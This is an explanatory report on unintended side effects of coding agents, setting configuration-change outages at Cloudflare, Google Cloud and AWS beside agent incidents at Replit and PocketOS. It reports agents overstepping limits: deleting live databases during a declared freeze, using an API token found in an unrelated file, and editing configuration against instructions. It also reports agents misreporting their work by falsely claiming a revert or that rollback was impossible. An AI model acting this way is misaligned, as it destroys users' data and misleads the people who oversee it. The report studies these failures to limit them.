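# Side effects of autonomous coding agents, and what configuration-change outages teach about limiting them

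## Coding agents, configuration and side effects

A coding agent is a language model that plans and carries out software work by editing files, running commands and calling online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the most widely used. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it, sometimes for hours, with little or no further help.

Coding agents sometimes make changes that the task did not call for, and some have deleted live company data. Operators of large websites have faced the same kind of accident for much longer. Many outages start with a change that an employee made on purpose, often to a setting rather than to the program itself, and operators have developed methods for limiting the damage. It is less clear how well those methods suit agents, because an agent works faster than an employee and one person can run several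 at once.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and outputs text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

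*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose complete loop fits in 18 lines of Python. Using a small commercial model, Ark solved eight of ten typical maintenance tasks. It can only list, read and search files, run a project's tests and return a proposed edit. How much harm an agent can do therefore depends far more on the tools attached to the loop than on the loop itself.

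Commercial agents have many more of them. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. All of that can happen inside one folder, but the agent can also use the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, to run anything the user could run. A programmer's computer often holds login keys for the company's cloud account (its rented servers and storage), passwords for its databases, and permission to start the deployment pipeline, the automated steps that release new software to customers. An agent that runs with the programmer's permissions has all of this access unless somebody has narrowed it. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin points out that tools from outside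 services do not run in that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

Some users already run coding agents on live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes a user whose sessions work directly on production infrastructure, the servers and services that customers depend on. The user checks each of the agent's actions by hand during these sessions. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with read-only access to a cloud environment, the cloud provider's command-line program and the text of a task. The agents received no inventory of the environment and no hint about where to look, and neither keeps a model of the environment from one question to the next. Because their access was read-only, a mistake could not damage anything. With write access, an agent in the same position would be changing a system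 whose layout it had worked out only minutes before.

The volume of agents' work grew quickly during 2026. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, programmers submit changes as pull requests, which are bundles of edits that a project's owners can review and accept. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub has also shown an app that runs agents on several projects in parallel (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

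These figures measure quantity, not quality, and cover only changes that pass through a code repository. An agent can run a command against a live database without creating a pull request, so the counts exclude some of the work with the most direct consequences.

### Code and configuration

Code is the set of instructions that a program follows. Configuration is data, such as settings, permissions and routing, that alters how running software behaves without changing its code. In an online shop, code calculates the price of a basket, while configuration holds the address of the database that stores the orders, the number of customers the site will serve at once, and the list of employees who may issue refunds. If somebody changes the database address, the same code will read and write a different set of orders.

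A configuration change is often a single line, but Rickard's *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?* gives several reasons for engineers to fear it more than new code. Programmers normally try a change on a test copy of the site first, which is informative because both copies run similar code. But their configuration has to differ, since the test copy needs its own web address and database. The live values therefore get their first real test on the live site.

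Some settings cannot be tested realistically. Rickard gives the example of Facebook's global outage in 2021, which he attributes to faulty configuration of BGP, the protocol that the internet's networks use to exchange routes. Engineers cannot build a private copy of the internet to test new routes. Rickard also complains that most configuration languages are untyped. A settings file will often accept a word where a number belongs, and the error appears only when the live software reads the file, whereas many programming languages would catch it before the program runs.

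The speed of configuration changes makes all of this worse. New code usually has to be built, tested and installed. Companies often let configuration skip some of those steps so that operators can switch off a broken feature at once, but the same fast channel can carry a mistake to every server within seconds.

Rickard's short essay has no counts to support its argument. He also doesn't mention that old settings, unlike deleted customer records, are usually easy to restore if someone kept a copy.

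For an agent, there is little difference between code and configuration, because both are usually text files in the same folder and the agent edits them with the same tool. Many companies also describe their servers in text files, so that one command creates or deletes real machines to match the text. Rickard recommends this practice, called infrastructure as code, because teams can test and review the files. However, a small mistake in one of these files can also remove a server.

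*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) recounts a developer's public complaint about Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the developer's account, they asked the agent to patch a live service and told it to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent edited the service's configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had reverted the edit. The instruction mentioned only code, but the developer clearly meant it to cover configuration too.

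### Terms for describing an accident

A side effect is a change that the user did not ask for and would not want. For example, an agent told to speed up an online shop's home page might delete a folder of old pictures that last month's newsletter still links to. If the agent installed a testing tool without being asked, that would usually not count as a side effect, because few users would mind.

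Side effects can occur without a crash. In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud resources for a development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large enterprises and duplicated existing services. It gave no warning, and the job looked finished. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

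The trigger of an outage is the event that sets it off, and the root cause is the underlying defect or weakness that let the trigger do harm. Suppose an employee publishes a new price list with one field empty, and the whole shop goes down. The trigger was publishing the list, and the root cause is that the shop's program crashes on an empty field when it could have kept the old price. Filling in the field brings the shop back, but the program will crash again the next time a field is empty. If an agent published the list, the defect may still have been in the program for years, and it is easy to miss if people blame the agent and look no further.

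An outage's trigger and its underlying weakness can be hard to tell apart while the outage is going on. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of jobs on the computers where it trains its models. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, in about two hours. Agents can therefore help repair outages as well as cause them. The upgrade was the trigger, and the weakness was its combination with a setting that few people would have thought to check.

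An action's blast radius is the set of systems, data and users it can harm. The faulty price list would cause errors for roughly one visitor in fifty if it went to one of the shop's fifty servers, and for every visitor if it went into a database that all the servers share. The blast radius depends on permissions and connections that exist before anyone acts, so an engineer can estimate it without knowing what will go wrong.

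Rollback means returning a system to its state before a change. When the shop restores yesterday's price list, the pages load again, but this doesn't recover the orders customers abandoned in the meantime or recall the confirmation emails sent with wrong prices. Claude Code has partial rollback built in. It takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind the edits. Anthropic warns that this covers only file changes. Actions on databases, outside services and deployments have no such snapshot.

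How bad an accident is depends largely on how far the damage reaches and how reversible it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* uses a 0-to-10 scale of harm that reflects both. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace, which is fully reversible, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10.

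### Accidents, attacks and mistakes nobody foresaw

An agent can delete the same database rows for quite different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal in a way the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge how far an action's effects reach and treat a shared database as a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported that it did not currently see this in practice.

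Overeagerness and honest mistakes belong to what Al Hasan and Biswas call operational safety, "unintended harm that arises during benign, goal-directed use", whereas prompt injection and deliberate misuse are security problems. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, also separates accidental damage from injection, and worries more about injection. An attacker looks for a gap in a defence and can keep trying until something gets through, whereas accidents happen without anyone looking for the gap. So a control that stops 99 accidents in 100 may be well worth having even if a determined attacker would get round it in an afternoon. Some controls help with both. For example, a login key without permission to delete blocks both accidental and malicious deletions.

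Accidents are hard to forbid in advance because people can rule out only the mistakes they have thought of. Valente added a line to Ark's standing instructions against editing unread files only after he noticed that the model sometimes proposed such edits. Instructions can also be lost during a session. When a long session fills the space available for the prompt, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early on may not survive. An agent may also break a rule that the user has stated outright, as the edited configuration file shows.

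Review before release also misses many bugs. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached the live site. That is a strong reason to run the review, but about two thirds of the bugs would still have gone through.

The central question is which limits on an action's consequences still hold when nobody can predict the mistake. Engineers who run large services restrict what a single action can reach, apply a change to a small part of the system before the rest, and keep a way to undo it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed reducing an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. None of these methods requires a list of possible mistakes, but each works only under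 certain conditions. Restricted permissions help only if someone drew the boundary in the right place, and a gradual release helps only if the harm shows up in the measurements before the change has gone everywhere. Undoing a change requires that the old state still exists. The penalty requires a usable measure of change, and it is far from clear that anyone has one for a company's live systems.

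## How often changes cause outages, and how small changes spread

Several companies that run large online services, along with some research groups, have sorted past outages by cause. The operators' own changes are usually the most common cause or close to it. The percentages differ a good deal, partly because the counts measure different things.

### Counting outages by cause

The largest sample comes from Google, where engineers write a postmortem after an outage to analyse what happened. They use a standard template that records the trigger and the root cause separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Binary pushes, which are releases of new program code, triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration pushes triggered 31%. Changes in user behaviour came third with 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

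Google's table of root causes does not include configuration. The largest category is "software", at about 41%, followed by failures in the development process (20%), complex behaviour of the whole system (17%), deployment planning (7%) and network failure (3%). The two tables are compatible because every outage has both a trigger and a root cause. A crash like the one caused by the shop's empty price field would count as a configuration push in the first table and probably as software in the second. So 31% is the share of outages that began with a configuration change, and in some unknown fraction of those the new configuration was correct.

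The root-cause shares add up to about 88%, so Google left out some smaller categories. The shares for the eight triggers add up to exactly 100%, so Google may have calculated them among those eight alone and ignored rarer triggers. The data are also old, and nobody outside the company can check how engineers filled in the template.

Outsiders have to rely on what operators choose to publish about their outages. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected failure reports on cloud, web and gaming services for *Cloud Uptime Archive*, and classified one year of cloud operators' reports by hand. Configuration errors were the leading cause in the 2020 reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, followed by overload and network problems. They led by the widest margin among outages that hit several regions at once (a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). Outages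 within a single region had several common causes. This difference makes sense, since a failed machine or an overload often affects only one region, while one setting can apply to all of them.

This count has large gaps. The operators gave no cause for 122 events, or about 46% of the total, which implies 267 events in all. Talluri and colleagues excluded Amazon Web Services (AWS) from the analysis because it had given a cause for only 2.1% of its events. After a few more exclusions, 136 outages remained. If configuration errors caused half of those, their share of all 267 could be anywhere from about 25% to about 75%, depending on what caused the excluded events. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that configuration errors were the leading cause among the outages that operators explained.

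Operators and their customers may also notice different failures. Talluri and colleagues compared official status pages with complaints on a public outage-reporting site. Four of GitHub's five major incidents and two of AWS's four matched a burst of complaints, but there was little overlap between the two sources for smaller incidents.

Researchers often repeat a third figure, 16% for Facebook. It comes from *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015), in which the company's own engineers describe its configuration tools. According to a summary of that paper, Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, the engineers looked at three months of high-impact incidents and found that 16% were related to configuration management. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues,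 2021) cites the figure more broadly, as the share of production incidents at Facebook to which misconfigurations contribute. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues, 2024) quotes it from Zhang and colleagues.

"Misconfiguration" is also too narrow a word for what Facebook's engineers counted. They divided the errors into obvious mistakes (such as typos), load problems that were hard to predict, and cases in which, as Ranković and colleagues put it, valid changes exposed software bugs. Facebook's 16% and Google's 31% can't be compared directly, because Facebook counted serious incidents over a single quarter and Google counted triggers over seven years.

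Two papers from October 2026 add newer data, though neither gives a comparable percentage. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* examines the changes engineers made after incidents at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. These changes were 4.6 times more likely than others to target server configuration. But engineers sometimes fix a code problem by adding a setting, so the ratio doesn't show that configuration caused the incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* gathers 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems and gives root causes for 911 of them, with configuration errors as one category. But 429 of the reports come from one company, Atlassian, so any percentage for the whole set would depend heavily on that company's systems and publishing habits.

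Industry reviews use even smaller samples. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, reviewed 11 of the biggest outages of 2025 and, according to Dubie in *Network World*, named frequent disruptive configuration changes as a key trend. One example was Asana, a project-management service that went down on two consecutive days in February. Because the 11 outages were hand-picked, they can illustrate the trend but can't show how common such changes are.

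### The risk of a single change

These counts can't be used to work out how likely a given change is to cause an outage, because they leave out the changes that caused none. If a company had 100 outages in a year, divided in Google's proportions, 37 would follow binary pushes and 31 would follow configuration pushes. If it made 1,000 binary pushes and 10,000 configuration pushes that year, 3.7% of the binary pushes and 0.31% of the configuration pushes would have caused an outage. A configuration push would be about one-twelfth as likely to cause an outage as a binary push, even though the two types caused similar shares of the outages. The numbers of pushes are invented, but it is realistic for configuration pushes to outnumber binary pushes. Zhang and colleagues noted that Facebook made thousands of configuration changes a day, far more than it made to source code.

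Somewhat better evidence comes from periods when people make fewer changes. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) plots the timing of incidents at Facebook that broke the company's internal reliability targets, most of them too minor for users to notice. Incidents were substantially rarer on weekends, although traffic stayed steady through the week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week in which employees write reviews of each other's performance. Maurer, who led the company's web foundation team, thought that changes by people caused a larger share of the remaining failures because Facebook's systems already repaired most machine failures automatically, not because people were careless.

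Talluri and colleagues found the same weekly pattern in cloud and web services, where most misconfiguration outages fell between Monday and Thursday. The timing suggests that changes caused the incidents, since there is no reason to expect hardware to fail less at weekends, but it does not prove it.

Continuous Delivery 2.0 reports that Facebook's configuration system still handled about a third of its busiest weekday volume on weekends, and that automated tools made 39% of all configuration changes. Facebook had fewer incidents when it made fewer changes. Coding agents can work through weekends and holidays, so a company that leaves them running may lose some of its quiet periods.

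The expected number of failures equals the number of changes multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week and 0.1% of them cause a failure. It can expect one failure a week. If agents raise the volume to 10,000 changes a week and the rate stays the same, it can expect ten. To get back to one, the company has to cut the failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%.

If 0.1% of changes cause a failure and failures are independent, a company making 1,000 changes a week has about a 37% chance of getting through the week without one. With 10,000 changes, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Agents' failures may not be independent, because many copies of one model, working from the same poor instruction, could repeat the same mistake across many projects. The average number of failures would not change, but they would arrive in clusters, and ten failures on one day are much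 harder for an engineering team to handle than ten spread over a week.

Better checking helps, but it is unlikely to reduce failures tenfold. If an automated review caught a third of them, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's retrospective on its own bugs, ten failures a week would fall to about seven.

This arithmetic is weak because it counts every change equally. Ten small changes may carry no more risk than the single large change they replace, and engineers generally find small changes easier to check. Not every edit by an agent reaches a live service. Project owners will have rejected some of the pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub, and many of those pull requests belong to projects with no customers, so the number of live changes may have grown more slowly than the number of pull requests.

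A company can also accept more failures if each does less harm. Ten outages that each affect a tenth of the users do about as much harm as one outage of the same length that affects everybody. The harm from each failure depends on how far a bad change can spread, and the operators' own reports are more informative about that than the counts are.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, a serious vulnerability became public in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to protect customers who had not yet fixed their sites. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's contents in memory to inspect them. Some React applications accept requests of up to one megabyte, so engineers began raising the limit to match.

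Cloudflare's engineers rolled out the new limit gradually and noticed along the way that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool and nobody needed it that day, so the engineers turned it off. This second change caused the outage. Cloudflare (2025) published an account with a minute-by-minute timeline the same day.

Engineers sent the switch-off through a global configuration system that delivers each change to the whole network within seconds. They sent it at 08:47 UTC, and by 08:48 it had reached every server. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic began returning error pages.

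The defect was in how Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that handles each request, processed firewall rules. Each rule has a filter that selects traffic and an action such as "block" or "log". The "execute" action runs another set of rules, and the testing tool relied on a rule with this action. Cloudflare had a killswitch for quickly disabling a troublesome rule. Engineers had used it several times before and followed its written procedure this time, but they had never before applied it to an "execute" rule.

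The killswitch worked as intended at first, and the proxy skipped the test rules. But a later step in the same program was written to collect the results of the "execute" rule without checking that a place to store them existed. Because the proxy had skipped the rule, there was none, and the program failed with an error on each request. The bug had been in the code for many years, but Cloudflare's newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have it. Cloudflare pointed out that languages with strong type systems prevent this sort of error because they make programmers account for missing values.

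Only customers who were still on Cloudflare's older proxy and also used its standard set of managed rules lost service. The outage was limited mostly by luck. Cloudflare happened to be partway through replacing the proxy, and had not split customers between the old and new versions as a safeguard against a bad configuration change.

Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts. Engineers reversed the switch-off 21 minutes later, at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the start. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company acknowledged that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem, and that some internal systems depended on others that were also down.

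Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November, when an automatic update to its bot-detection system distributed a file that its software could not handle. The network failed to deliver much of its traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Afterwards the company decided to release configuration in stages, as it already did with software, but it had not finished this work when the December outage began.

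A simple check on configuration files would have helped in only one of the two cases. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare described a new rule that makes its systems refuse data they cannot read and keep using the old version. This would have stopped the November file, but not the December instruction, which the servers could read and carried out. Catching that instruction would have required either a program that tolerated the missing result or a release that reached a few servers before the rest. Cloudflare has since finished a broader programme that includes safer configuration changes, and says this work would have avoided both outages.

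### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Customers of Google Cloud reach its services through APIs, which let one program send requests to another. Before letting a request through, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within their quota, the limit on how much of a service they may use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database. Quotas apply worldwide, though, so Google copies the quota policies to all the regional databases almost instantly.

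On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, and nothing went wrong. But the code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none appeared during the rollout. The staged release therefore tested everything except the part that later failed, according to Google's own report, which is available in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

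That part had no code to handle missing data, so if a policy had a blank field, the program tried to use the missing data and crashed. The programmers also hadn't put the feature behind a flag, a setting that would have let Google turn on the new code for a few projects at a time, starting with its own. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases and reached every region within seconds. Google's preliminary report, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces in part, attributes the policy to an automated quota update. In each region, Service Control read the policy and crashed, then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. API requests failed across Google Cloud and in Google Workspace, the company's office software.

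The regional design would have limited the damage from many other faults. If a machine had failed in Iowa or a database had broken in Belgium, the other regions could have kept running. The design offered no protection here because every region ran the same program and read the same data. To estimate a change's blast radius, an engineer therefore needs to know what the regions share as well as where the servers are.

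Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the root cause within ten. They had already built a "red-button", a control for switching off the new policy checks. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the outage and had reached all regions within 40. Smaller regions started to recover first.

During recovery in some of the largest regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and increasingly long time before each retry, but Service Control had no such delay. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the load to other databases. The region in Iowa took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, and according to the preliminary report, the whole incident lasted three hours.

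The outage also disabled some of the tools for tracking it. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page was down. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. It plans to let Service Control keep serving requests when such a check fails, which engineers call failing open. This seems reasonable for quotas, where the risk is that a few customers briefly use more than their allowance, but it would be a much worse idea for a check on who may read private data.

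### AWS, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage started because two copies of an ordinary automated program interfered with each other, not because of an operator's command or a language model. It began in the company's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October (20 October in Europe).

DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services rely on. To connect to it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory, which returns the numerical addresses of available machines. The addresses change constantly as Amazon adds capacity or takes faulty machines out of use, so software keeps the directory up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two parts of this software. A Planner periodically produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. An Enactor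 then writes the plan into the directory. For safety, three Enactors run independently in separate locations.

The accident was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
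3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been right when it made it, but it was now badly out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just come into use. Every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared from the directory.

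Each step was normal on its own. The system was supposed to apply plans and delete old ones, and it had a check to prevent old plans from replacing new ones. It had three Enactors so that it could tolerate the failure of one, but the race could happen only if at least two were running. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

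AWS writes that a "latent defect" triggered the incident and also names the race condition as its root cause. Under the definitions in Google's postmortems, the trigger would more naturally be the delayed update that exposed the defect. Operators use "trigger" and "root cause" inconsistently, which is another reason to be careful with totals that combine several companies' reports.

The bad DNS record affected a single region, but the damage spread to programs that depended on DynamoDB. Those that needed a new connection failed immediately, including many of Amazon's own services. Engineers identified the record as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored it by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded the old DNS records they had stored.

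By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. An EC2 management system holds a short-term lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. As leases ran out during the night, EC2 could no longer start new machines on those servers, though customers' existing machines kept working.

When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that requests expired before the system could finish them, and each expired request went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected computers in the management system, and by 5:28 the system had restored all the leases.

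Another backlog followed, and new virtual machines started before their network settings reached them. Health checks run by the load balancers, which share traffic among machines, alternated between failing and passing, even though the machines were often working. Automatic safeguards then took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off part of that automation at 9:36 a.m. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after the empty record appeared.

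Customers of Amazon's Redshift database in every region lost one way of signing in for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up user groups through a service in Virginia. Most customers in other regions probably didn't know their databases depended on that service. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### The common pattern

In all three outages, a change that looked acceptable triggered a defect that had been harmless until then. The Google policy was the most questionable of the changes because it had blank fields, but the databases accepted it. The Cloudflare switch-off was a routine step under a written procedure. The old AWS plan had passed its check.

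A reviewer who looked only at the change would have had little chance of stopping any of these outages. To predict the Cloudflare outage, for example, a reviewer would have needed to know that one line in an old program assumed a skipped rule had left results behind. An agent that proposed disabling the same tool could have accurately described the tool and the reason for disabling it without giving any hint of the outage that would follow.

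The harm also spread much faster than engineers could repair it. All times below run from the start of the outage.

| Outage | Bad data in place | Engineers found the cause | Change reversed or bypassed | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 1 minute | time not given | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Google Cloud | seconds | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | up to about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| AWS | at once | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |

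Operators deliberately build systems that distribute changes quickly. Tang and colleagues report that in 2015, Facebook's system took about 15 seconds to send an approved configuration change to hundreds of thousands of servers. Cloudflare offers similar speed to its customers, who may need a new security rule during an attack, but it concluded that its own teams rarely need that speed.

Recovery is slower because it takes more steps. Engineers have to notice the failure, work out which of many recent changes caused it, and get access to the controls. Reversing the change was enough for Cloudflare because its proxy could then handle the next request normally. At Google and AWS, the interruption led to queues and restarts that kept services down after the original fault was gone, and restoring the old settings would not have cleared them.

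AWS fits the pattern least well, since its bad record stayed in one region and most of the damage came through other services. In *Looking Ahead*, ThousandEyes' outlook for 2026, Hicks writes that the company's analysts had almost always been able to name a root cause, such as a misconfiguration or a power failure, but that some of 2025's most notable outages were exceptions. The AWS outage shows why a single label can be unsatisfactory, since "race condition" explains the first two and a half hours well but the next twelve rather poorly.

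The pattern continued on 27 February 2026, when Google Cloud changed the configuration of a safety filter shared by all its Gemini language models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the change activated code that handled certain requests badly. The filter lost capacity, and customers got overload errors from every Gemini model on the service. Monitoring raised an alert after 17 minutes. Engineers rolled the change back and added capacity, and service was fully restored after one hour and 58 minutes.

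These four outages are a biased sample. Companies write long public reports about their worst outages, and seldom about a bad setting that broke only ten servers. So the four are good evidence of how a small change can become a large failure, but not of how often that happens.

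## Incidents in which coding agents damaged live systems

Accidents involving coding agents are harder to reconstruct than ordinary outages. Cloudflare, Google and AWS each published a technical account of their failures, but most of the public evidence about agents comes from customers' posts, short replies by the companies involved, and newspaper reports that rely on leaked documents and unnamed employees. Both sides also have a motive to shift blame, the customer to the supplier and the supplier to the customer's settings. In the five cases below, from 2025 and 2026, they agree on enough to show roughly what happened, though five hand-picked cases can't show how common such accidents are.

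### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, spent nine days building an app there. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked the agent for a user interface for a database of business contacts.

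Lemkin then declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased the records. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the loss at records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, figures that came from the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run database commands without permission.

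The agent could reach the live records because the app had only one database. Replit used it for both testing and the published app, and SaaStr admitted that nobody there had imagined the two shared a database. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and Replit's software did not block changes while it was in force. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the same eleven warnings in connection with a different fault, a 4,000-record database that the agent had filled with fictional people, so it is unclear which instruction Lemkin was repeating.

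The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore it. But Lemkin tried a rollback about a day after he reported the deletion, and it worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged its account.

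Masad disputed very little. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem (NDTV, 2025). The Fast Company article described the event more mildly, noting that the data was recovered and that vibe coders may misunderstand what an agent can do.

Within days Replit began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use, and its *Production Databases* now describes this arrangement as standard. Because the agent is confined to the test database by default, the reason it issues a destructive command no longer matters much. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the agent can still make changes in its normal mode. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that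 nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps, and he reported that the agent broke the next freeze seconds later.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He published it the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

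The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single deletion request. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

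The volume held the live database. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Its request identified the volume by a code and did not indicate which environment the volume belonged to.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could delete storage. He complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a reply published by Railway, its employee Abdelwahab agreed that this token opened the whole account. He wrote that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or one environment within it, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both men may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit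 where a program can act, whereas Crane also wanted to limit which operations it could perform. A token for staging alone would probably have protected the live database.

Railway also deleted volumes immediately when the request came through its API, whereas volumes that customers deleted through the website stayed recoverable for 48 hours. A Railway employee told another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

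On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were no longer in the PocketOS database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

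The disruption lasted longer than the 30 hours often given in press reports, which is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives that figure for the outage but also reports that Railway took two days to recover the data. The disruption was only partial for some of that time, because Crane's customers were working again by the time he posted, though with large gaps in their records.

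On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Those 30 minutes seem to be counted from a later conversation, because Crane's Saturday post already quotes a public reply from Cooper. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

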